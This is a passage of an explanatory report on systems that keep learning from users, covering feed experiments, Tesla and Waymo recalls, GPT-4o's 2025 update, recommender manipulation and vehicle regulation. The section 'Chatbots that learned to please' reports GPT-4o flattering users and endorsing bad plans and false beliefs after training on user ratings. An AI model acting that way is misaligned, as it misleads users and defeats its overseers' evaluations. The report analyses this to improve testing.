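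The algorithm favoured conservative content. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts were 1.0 points more common, and posts by news organisations were 15.5 points less common. The shift in attitudes seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Under the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation of user tampering, conservative posts would have strengthened Democrats' opposition, but there was no sign of this.

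Another independent experiment on X used a browser extension to reorder the algorithmic feed, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. This changed users' affective polarisation. An outside researcher, commenting for Science Media Centre España, suggested that earlier experiments had found so little because changing how many posts people see from each side often has little effect, whereas changing how much hostility they see has a measurable one. The experiment measured only short-term effects, and because it took place at the height of the 2024 US election campaign, the size of the change may be different in calmer periods.

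### Why the political results differ

Short exposure could easily explain the weak effects found by Liu, Hu and colleagues. If opinions changed as gradually as users' responses to advertisements at Google, 23 minutes of exposure would produce almost no measurable change. But duration cannot explain the difference between the Meta and X results, because the Meta experiment ran longer than the one on X and found no change.

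Gauthier and colleagues argue that the Meta users had already adapted to the algorithm. On X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts. Their chronological feeds also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the algorithm would still have affected what they saw through the accounts they now followed. Switching off an algorithm after years of use may therefore change little.

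The experiment on X supports this explanation because both results come from the same platform in the same weeks. The test of switching the algorithm off also had three times as many people as the test of switching it on, enough to detect a reversal of the same size. Earlier experiments in which people left Facebook also support the explanation. One in 2018 reduced polarisation, and leaving a platform removes the accounts a person follows as well as the algorithm.

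But nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The researchers inferred the lasting effect by comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had kept the default. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who choose their own settings may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. With Google's design, the researchers could have measured the lasting effect directly by returning everyone who started on the chronological feed to it after seven weeks, then surveying them again a few months later.

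Differences between platforms are also a plausible cause. In 2023, X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, so it could push the average opinion in one direction. An algorithm that gave each side more of its own content might leave the average unchanged while driving the sides apart. But that would have increased polarisation, which did not change on Meta's platforms either. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, so X's tendency was not simply the result of Elon Musk's takeover in 2022.

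Companies can also change their algorithms during an experiment without telling anyone. Suppose a platform halves the hostile content in its algorithmic feed midway through a test. The comparison remains fair because users were assigned their feeds at random, but the result averages the effects of two different algorithms. An effect that was strong in the first month and absent in the second could look like a weak effect throughout. Gauthier and colleagues say they could not rule out such changes. Working with the company may make them easier to detect, but it raises doubts about the study's independence.

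Even a stable experiment would miss what happens when everyone uses the same algorithm. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write angrier ones, which also reach chronological feeds. As Milli and colleagues point out, comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds would then understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm would have changed both. This limitation applies equally to the experiments on Meta's platforms and on X.

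### Testing the learning itself

None of these experiments on commercial platforms compares a feed that keeps learning with the same feed after it has stopped:

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Exposure | The feed's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised or popular podcasts | Two weeks | Stopped in both groups |
| Milli and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological tweets | About 20 tweets | A single snapshot |
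| Meta's 2020 experiment | Algorithmic or chronological feed | Up to three months | Not varied separately |
| Liu, Hu and colleagues | Slant of the recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Replaced by a slant that the researchers set |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | A person's own choices or recommendations | 60 videos | Left running for all bots |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed | Seven weeks | Not varied separately |

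In a second test, Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closest to measuring how the feed itself adapts. Their bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly centrist channels. The recommendations beside each video lost their far-right leaning within about 30 videos. The home page changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos first, the home page took longer to adjust, but the recommendations beside each video did not.

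These changes almost certainly came from user memory. The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their accounts, a little over 150, were far too few to have much effect on the parameters YouTube uses for its whole audience. The test therefore shows how quickly YouTube responds to a person whose tastes have already changed, but not how people respond to the feed, because the bots' tastes were fixed in advance.

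*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a mathematical model and simulations with interactive experiments on hundreds of people, in which the rankings changed as participants responded to them. It concludes that rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings both increase extremism and polarisation. The experiments make the predicted feedback loop more credible because real people supplied the responses. But a ranking based on popularity is much simpler than a neural network trained on years of behaviour, and experiments on hundreds of people give little indication of how fast such a loop would develop among millions.

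A direct test on a commercial feed would need more than one group with learning and one without. People might leave a feed that has stopped learning simply because it is out of date, and researchers could mistake the cost of old data for a benefit of the feedback loop. Three groups, all starting with the same model, would avoid this:

| Group | How its feed learns | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
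| Frozen | Not at all after the first day | The starting model |
| Fresh | From other people, who see partly random selections | New videos and changing events |
| Loop | From its own users' responses to its own choices | Nothing, since this is the ordinary arrangement |

The gap between the frozen and fresh groups would show the value of recent data, and the gap between the fresh and loop groups would show what happens when a feed learns from behaviour it has influenced. The loop group's model would have to train only on that group's data, because in many ordinary A/B tests both versions learn from a shared log, so each influences the other and the difference between them shrinks. User memory should work the same way for everyone, or a fourth group could have it switched off to measure its separate effect.

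The test should last at least three months, judging by Google's experience. All three groups would then get the same feed for a few weeks, with their histories cleared, so that any remaining difference would be in the people. Besides time spent in the app, the researchers would need to measure the variety of what people watched, collect ratings of individual videos like those Milli and colleagues collected, and survey people's attitudes, including those of people who had left.

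Such an experiment would also need many participants. Gauthier and colleagues detected a shift of 0.12 standard deviations with about 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed. Continued learning is only part of the difference between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so its effect could well be smaller. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Three groups of 2,400 would be a tiny share of any large platform's users, but a separate model trained on so few people would give poor recommendations, so the groups would have to be much larger.

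Only the company can stop its own model from learning. Outside researchers could run a more limited experiment with a browser extension that reorders posts, like the one used on X in 2024. The extension would use the researchers' own ranking model, which would keep learning for half of the participants and stop learning for the other half. The platform's algorithm would still choose which posts reached the extension, and it would keep learning from both halves.

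## What recalls, failures and crash records show

Recalls, crash records and public failures come from products in ordinary use, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for in an experiment. News reports often say that a system "learned" an odd behaviour, even when engineers wrote it as a rule. If the system did learn the behaviour, it may have done so from its users or from other data. The origin affects the repair, because engineers can switch off a rule but usually have to retrain the model to remove a learned behaviour.

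### Two kinds of rolling stop

In a rolling stop, a driver slows down at a stop sign without halting. Tesla's cars have done this for two different reasons.

Tesla programmed the first version of a function called "rolling stop" and sent it to early users of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in an update on 20 October 2020, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Manufacturers file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, when they recall a vehicle. The function let a car roll through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph under certain conditions, according to the filing as quoted by The Brake Report. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no related crashes or injuries. Tesla turned the function off with an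 over-the-air update, which it describes in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*.

In 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated FSD 12, which had learned to drive by imitating people. InsideEVs reported that the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, said only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely. Its training examples came largely from people driving Teslas, so the model learned the habit from users, although not from their reactions to FSD.

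Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Elluswamy's percentage suggests why this took special effort. If one driver in 200 stops fully, a million recorded stops contain only 5,000 good examples. Engineers could train on those alone, or keep all the recordings and count each full stop 199 times as much as a rolling one, so that the two kinds have equal total weight. The percentage is Tesla's own and depends on how strictly the company defines a full stop. The training seems to have only partly worked, since the car rolled through a stop during the demonstration.

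### Traffic violations under FSD

In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles then equipped with its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. The cars could fail to stop completely at a junction, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane (Fortune, 2023). That software still relied heavily on hand-written driving rules. Tesla replaced these with an end-to-end network, first on city streets and then, in September 2024, on motorways (Fortune, 2025).

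In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, some of cars running red lights. NHTSA later sent Tesla a request for information that also asked about cars that ignored wrong-way signs, drove straight on from turn-only lanes, or turned from lanes meant for going straight. NHTSA uses such a request to gather evidence, not to declare a defect, and it is unclear how close the agency is to a conclusion.

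Driving straight on from a turn-only lane appears in both the 2023 recall and the new investigation, so cars made this mistake before and after Tesla switched to learned driving. The investigation covers every version of FSD, so a total would mix programmed and learned behaviour. In *Article 39*, a document about European approval, Tesla says that the current network imitates good human driving and that its handling of traffic rules emerges from this training. A violation by a recent version is therefore probably a failure of learning. The car might have copied drivers who ignore lane markings, or it might have misread the markings, and engineers would need the recording to tell which.

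A separate investigation concerns crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, which impair FSD's cameras. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, its highest level, in March 2026, and it now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. FSD is supposed to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. It failed to do so in time in nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla updated the detection software after the death, but later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has made clear whether the detector's weakness was learned or programmed.

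### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for these buses but then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars drove on after stopping for school buses. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

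The feature was programmed, but it is unclear from the report whether the new prediction method came from retraining or from a change in design. If Waymo trained it on new data, the data were probably recordings of other road users, not of its passengers. In the laboratory tests of updated planners, training damaged a model's own abilities, whereas here a change to one part of the software made an older, unchanged part behave badly. Testing the new prediction method on its own might therefore not have revealed the fault.

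Waymo noticed the first case through its own monitoring on 22 September and found the cause in October. It installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to file a recall. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Violations continued after the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo on 20 November that five had occurred since 5 November. This is weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes bus camera footage of a violation on 19 December. That violation is much stronger evidence. By then Waymo had also spent four hours testing two cars with seven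 buses the district provided.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 violations documented in roughly the first three months of the school year, up to 24 November. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, an increase of five in about seven weeks that included the winter holidays. The fix seems to have made violations less frequent but not stopped them.

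In one of the later violations, the decisive mistake was a person's rather than the car's. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five vehicles that were not Waymo's also passed the bus. The query may reflect a weakness in the car's software, but an update that corrected only its reasoning about blocked buses would not have prevented the violation.

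In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents" came after the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If there had been ten violations in the two months before the fix and 15 in the year after it, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.25.

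Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, especially if the fleet has grown, but the period includes the summer holidays. A car can also pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a regular comparison between its cars and human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

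| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo takes the benchmark from police records of crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary greatly within a city. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

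Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to this kind of comparison because it sets new cars with expensive sensors against a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mainly show the value of automatic braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that partly answers this objection. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, nearly the same as the 92% reduction against all human-driven cars.

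The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Crash rates ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The full paper, *Rise of the machines*, concludes that reading crash descriptions to select comparable crashes will become impractical as fleets grow.

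Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places, but they are not evidence about any particular software update. The fault that led cars to pass school buses did not appear in the crash figures because it caused no collisions. In the 170-million-mile edition, which included the months of the faulty release, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The figure rose to 94% in the 220-million-mile edition, which Waymo (2026) published in June, and then to 95%.

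An average over all past miles also changes slowly. Suppose an update had doubled the injury crash rate over the latest 51 million miles, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million. The overall rate would have risen to about 0.80, and the published reduction would have fallen from 82% to 79%. A reader could easily attribute that drop to chance or to expansion into a harder city.

Separating the figures by release would exclude miles driven by older releases but leave too few crashes to compare. At four million miles a week, a release in service for nine weeks would cover 36 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, it would average about 0.4 serious crashes over that distance. A release twice as dangerous would average about 0.8, so either one might have none or one. Waymo acknowledges that dividing its miles into smaller parts makes differences harder to detect, and says it checks each release by other methods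 before using it.

### Drivers who get used to the car

A car with partial automation, unlike a robotaxi, has a driver who can adapt to it. IIHS warns that supervising such a car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Trials in which researchers filmed drivers for several weeks show how this excessive trust develops.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month. Ten drove a car that controlled its own speed, and ten drove a Volvo that could also keep itself in the middle of the lane. By the end, drivers using the Volvo's lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start. The exact ratio is uncertain because each group had only ten people.

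The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported a similar pattern in 2019. Owners of cars with such systems were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when using them as when driving without them, while people who had borrowed a car for a few weeks were less distracted with the systems on. Owners may differ from borrowers in other ways, but the results suggest that drivers become less careful as they get used to the systems.

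IIHS later gave 14 people who had never used Autopilot, a simpler system than FSD, a Tesla equipped with it for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. Over the month they learned to respond before the reminders became more insistent, but they also did more unrelated things between reminders.

None of these trials set out to test an update, but their results suggest what one might do. A driver learns where a familiar car makes mistakes and watches more closely there. If an update removes a mistake at one junction and introduces another on a quiet road, the driver will be alert in the wrong place. Even an update that makes mistakes rarer can increase the danger if the driver relaxes. In an invented example, a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, which leaves one uncaught mistake every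 10,000 miles. After an update, the car makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, but the driver catches just 85%, which leaves one uncaught mistake every 6,667 miles.

Takeovers would fall by about 91% in this example, which a developer might read as pure progress. The developer could learn more by also measuring where drivers look in the weeks after an update. It could tell drivers which of the car's behaviours have changed, although many people don't read release notes.

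### Chatbots that learned to please

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and withdrew it after it began posting racist messages within a day. Some of its worst posts came from a programmed function that let users tell it to repeat whatever they wrote, so Tay only partly fits its reputation as the standard example of a system that users corrupt by teaching it. It may have learned other offensive replies from its conversations. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but its explanation was too brief to show which posts were repeated and which were learned.

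OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, is a clearer case of learning from users. After the update reached users on 25 April, many noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad plans and false beliefs. OpenAI described the causes in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had added these marks as a new reward signal in the reinforcement learning for this update. A thumbs-up is a proxy objective because it shows that someone liked an answer, not that the answer was correct or useful. OpenAI concluded that its training changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

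The effect of the new signal depends on its weight. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the new thumbs-up signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal counts for a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.925 to 0.825. If both count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3. Users can produce this result without intending to if each is slightly more likely to reward a compliment.

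Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI used no specific test for flattery in deciding on the release, and it trusted the favourable numbers.

The A/B test failed to catch the problem because it relied on much the same information as training. If users reward flattery in the training data, a test of what users like will probably favour the flattering model too. Random assignment makes the comparison fair but does not correct a poor measure. The harm may also come after the user has approved the response, when somebody acts on bad advice. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem on Twitter, where people rated the political tweets chosen by an engagement-based algorithm below those in a chronological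 feed.

OpenAI first changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this because the update was a separate model and the old one still existed. A system that trains online would need a saved copy from before the problem began, and engineers would have to work out when that was.

### Coordinated manipulation of recommenders

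GPT-4o's users were giving honest reactions, but some people deliberately send a recommendation engine false signals, for example, to promote a product, a song or a political message. Groups do this with fake or stolen accounts, or by organising real people to act together.

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) documented manipulation of Twitter's list of trending topics. Groups of accounts posted a chosen phrase at the same time and then deleted the posts, so people who looked later found little sign of the campaign. The paper identified more than 19,000 false trends and 108,000 accounts that had taken part, some of them stolen from their owners. These trends made up at least 20% of the top ten worldwide. The case shows that manipulation can reach a large share of what a platform displays, although the list responded to user activity through a programmed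 rule about popularity rather than a model that learned users' tastes.

A place on the list does not prove that anyone changed their behaviour. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured such changes more directly by giving randomly chosen comments on a news discussion site a single false upvote as soon as they appeared. On average, these comments ended with scores 25% higher than comments left alone. Other users largely corrected false downvotes. One early false upvote can therefore attract real ones, which are much harder to identify as a product of manipulation. The effect could be much larger or smaller on a personalised video feed.

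New items are the most vulnerable to manipulation because they have few honest responses. Suppose eight of the first 100 viewers finish a video. If 40 false accounts also play it to the end, its completion rate rises from 8% to 34%. If the same 40 accounts play a video that 990 of 9,900 viewers have finished, its rate rises only from 10% to 10.4%. Manipulators can therefore exploit the exploration that a feed uses to discover good new videos.

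Platforms can limit how much any one account contributes, give less weight to new accounts, look for groups that act together unusually often, and hold back suspicious activity until they have checked it. Each defence has drawbacks. Giving new accounts less weight also reduces the influence of real newcomers, and fans who all watch a new video within an hour may look like a coordinated group. Holding back activity for checks conflicts with the aim of training on it within minutes. If a system trains on false activity before the platform detects it, deleting the records does not undo the changes to the system's parameters, and engineers may have to restore an earlier version and train it again on cleaned data.

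### From cases to rates

A single confirmed case proves that a failure can happen. The stopped Waymo in Austin showed that the November fix had not ended the violations. A case can also reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test, such as a remote assistant's wrong answer. Finding out how often a failure happens also requires knowing how many times it could have happened.

| Case | Origin of the behaviour | Number reported | Opportunities for it to happen |
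|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stops, 2020 to 2022 | Programmed | 53,822 vehicles recalled | Stops made with the function on: unknown |
| Rolling stops in FSD 12 | Learned from human drivers | One in a demonstration | Stops made by that version: unknown |
| Violations under FSD | Programmed and learned versions together | 58 reports at the start | Miles driven by each version: not separated |
| Waymo and school buses | Programmed feature and a changed prediction method | 24 in Austin by mid-January 2026 | Meetings with stopped buses: unknown |
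| GPT-4o's flattery | Learned from user ratings and other signals | Many public examples | Share of all answers: unknown |
| False trends on Twitter | Programmed response to user activity | More than 19,000 | At least 20% of the worldwide top ten |

Only the last case comes with a proportion, because the researchers could compare the false trends with the whole list.

The counts also depend on how violations and crashes are detected and reported. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, and they record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, School Transportation News reports. A city without such cameras might have as many violations by Waymo's cars but record none. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in the same way. The agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting in the low-visibility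 investigation. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little from them. Companies must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily.

A record with no failures can show that the failure rate is probably low if the number of opportunities is known. If Waymo's updated cars had met 300 stopped school buses without a violation, one could be about 95% confident that their true violation rate was below 1%. With 3,000 buses, the limit would be 0.1%. Eight months without a citation could correspond to either number, and Waymo's statement does not include the number of buses.

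## How a system that keeps changing is tested and regulated

A clean record is evidence only about the software that produced it. Suppose Waymo's cars met 300 stopped school buses without a violation but received an update after the 200th. Only the last 100 results would apply to the version now on the road, so the upper limit on its violation rate would be 3% instead of 1%. With any system that keeps changing, the next version may arrive before there is enough evidence about the current one.

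### How many miles one version needs

Statisticians call the shortcut behind these percentages the rule of three. If fatal crashes happen at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

To show a rate below 1 death per 100 million miles, a little better than the US average, a fleet must therefore drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the distance rises to 474 million miles.

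At four million miles a week, driving 300 million miles takes 75 weeks. Nine weeks without a death would show only that a release's death rate was below 8.3 per 100 million miles. Showing that one version is safer than another would take far more driving. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 death per 100 million miles to 0.8, each version would have to drive about 35 billion miles.

Instead of serious crashes, developers can count more common events, such as hard braking. If the target is less than one event per 10,000 miles, 30,000 miles without one are enough. But these events are useful only if they rise and fall with serious crashes, and an update can change that relationship. For example, a more cautious version might brake hard more often but crash less.

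### What the next version may inherit

How many of the miles a car drove before an update still count should depend on what the update changed. A new parking menu doesn't change how the car behaves on a motorway, so its earlier motorway miles should still count. If the maker has retrained the whole driving model, not all of the earlier miles should count.

Engineers can try to reuse part of the old safety record by running the same driving recordings through the old and new versions to find where they would drive differently. Suppose they differ on one mile in 1,000. The old record is still good evidence about the other 999. If the changed miles may add at most 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles to the overall rate, the death rate on those miles can be at most one per million miles. Showing this takes three million changed miles without a death, and a car on ordinary roads would have to drive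 three billion miles to encounter that many.

A small change therefore doesn't make road testing much shorter, but it lets engineers concentrate their tests on the affected situations, which they can repeat on a track or in simulation. The result depends on how realistic those tests are.

The comparison must cover the car's behaviour as well as its code, because an update to one part can make another misbehave, as happened with Waymo's school-bus fault. It also needs closed-loop tests, because recordings alone have the limits of open-loop evaluation. An authority could reasonably accept much of the old evidence after a narrow change to a separate component, but much less after a change to an end-to-end network, where training can alter every parameter.

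### Checks before and after release

Developers can't establish the crash rate of each version before releasing it, so they rely on a series of cheaper checks.

Engineers can test every version of a car's driving software on the same fixed set of scenes to detect whether it has lost a known ability. They must deliberately include rare dangers in the set. They also need a second set that they seldom use, because repeatedly choosing the version with the best score on the first set favours versions that happen to suit those scenes. They need to add new scenes to both sets as roads change.

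Comparing each candidate with the version in service catches a gradual decline that a fixed pass mark can miss. If the pass mark is 90, successive versions could score 97, 95, 93 and 91 and all pass. Keeping one older version as a permanent reference also helps, because losses that each fall within the margin of error can add up to a measurable drop from that version.

Counting the cases that only the new version fails reveals losses that an average can hide, as PlanTF's averages did. Engineers should rerun those cases to rule out chance, then judge how serious the remaining failures are, since failing to stop for a child matters more than parking badly.

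A staged release catches faults that nobody thought to test for, while few people face the risk. If 1,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, they cover 210,000 miles in a week. They have about a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once every 70,000 miles, but only a 2% chance of encountering one that occurs once every ten million. Early users may also live in similar places or be more attentive than other drivers.

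Monitoring after the full release can catch these rarer faults and problems that develop as roads or users change. It works only if the developer measures the right thing. GPT-4o's user ratings were favourable even though the model flattered users, so they did not alert OpenAI to the problem. Similarly, a car maker that tracked only how often drivers took over from the software could mistake a fall caused by inattention for an improvement in the software.

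Rollback restores an earlier version of the system, which limits how long a fault lasts once engineers have found it by other means. It requires a saved copy that still works with the current hardware and data. It can also bring back a fault that the update had fixed, so engineers sometimes have to judge which of the two faults is less harmful.

### When updates arrive every minute

Monolith sends changed embeddings to ByteDance's live service about once a minute. If a reviewer needed an hour for each update, the company would need 60 reviewers on duty at all times.

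An automated A/B test would also be too slow. Suppose users click on 5% of recommendations, and engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4.95%. They need about three million recommendations in each group, which takes 50 minutes at 1,000 a second. About 50 more updates arrive in that time. A decline in satisfaction or variety could take weeks to appear.

Engineers can set the system to stop training automatically when it exceeds certain limits. They might limit how much parameters can change in an hour, how much one group of accounts can contribute, or how far predicted click rates can differ from real ones. But if the system updates every minute, a check that wrongly stops 1% of good updates would interrupt it about 14 times a day, and a looser check would let through more bad updates.

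Small losses can also add up even when each update stays within its limit. If each update made a feed 0.01% worse, the feed would be about 13% worse after a day. Comparing the live model with a frozen copy from the previous day or week would catch this, and engineers could restore that copy if the live model had become worse.

Carmakers have less reason than feed operators to retrain their systems often. If a road closes, the carmaker can update the map without changing how the car drives.

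### UN and EU rules for vehicles

In Europe and many other places, a maker can't sell a kind of vehicle until an authority confirms that it meets the rules, a process called type approval. In the US, makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can intervene later through recalls. Many countries that use type approval apply common standards from a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum, whose members include countries outside Europe.

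UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates, and the EU has made it mandatory, as Connected Automated Driving's *EU-Level* explains. A maker must have an audited process for managing updates, record the software in each vehicle, and check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the maker must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Other updates can go ahead without that step. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous software or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't oblige a maker to roll back an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly.

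UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer must notify the authority when it changes the system's design or characteristics. The authority can then accept the change, ask for more tests or require a new approval. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the distance driven with the system and any crashes it knows of that caused an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag. If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must separate the results from before and after the change. This addresses a weakness of the US investigation of FSD, which mixes reports about different versions.

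UNECE also recognises that drivers tend to supervise less closely as a system gets better, so the car must monitor their attention. The maker must also plan ways to encourage drivers to review information about the system, such as regular notices at the start of a trip. The rule's provisions on changes, reports and software identification do not mention learning. An April 2026 proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would clarify how to judge repeatable test results for algorithms that do not follow fixed rules.

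UN Regulation 185 covers systems that do all the driving. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Makers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not create an unreasonable risk. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approach relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on this case, the maker's safety management and monitoring once the system is in use. This approach suits a system with many versions, but it gives the maker much of the responsibility for producing the evidence.

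A UN vehicle rule enters into force unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025), so Regulation 185 could not take effect before late December 2026. China's own standard for automated driving will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking. The manufacturer must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Besides considering simulations, the approval authority must run or witness physical tests. When the system records an event such as a collision, the record must identify the software version in use.

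The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. It allowed unlimited production of vehicles with automated parking, which had previously been limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. It also added parking tests and a maximum speed of 30 km/h, but no new conditions for learning.

### Whether a car may learn after approval

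The EU's 2022 regulation is the only one of these rules known to mention learning directly. It requires the maker to document its data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". The Commission probably did not mean to ban such algorithms, since the requirement would then have little purpose.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Learning in the vehicle after approval |
|---|---|---|
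| UN Regulation 156 | In force | No specific provision; the rule concerns new software versions |
| UN Regulation 171 | In force | Not mentioned in the provisions on changes, reports and software identification |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Not mentioned in the published summaries |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Mentioned; the maker must document the data processing |
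| EU Regulation 2026/481 | In force | No new conditions |

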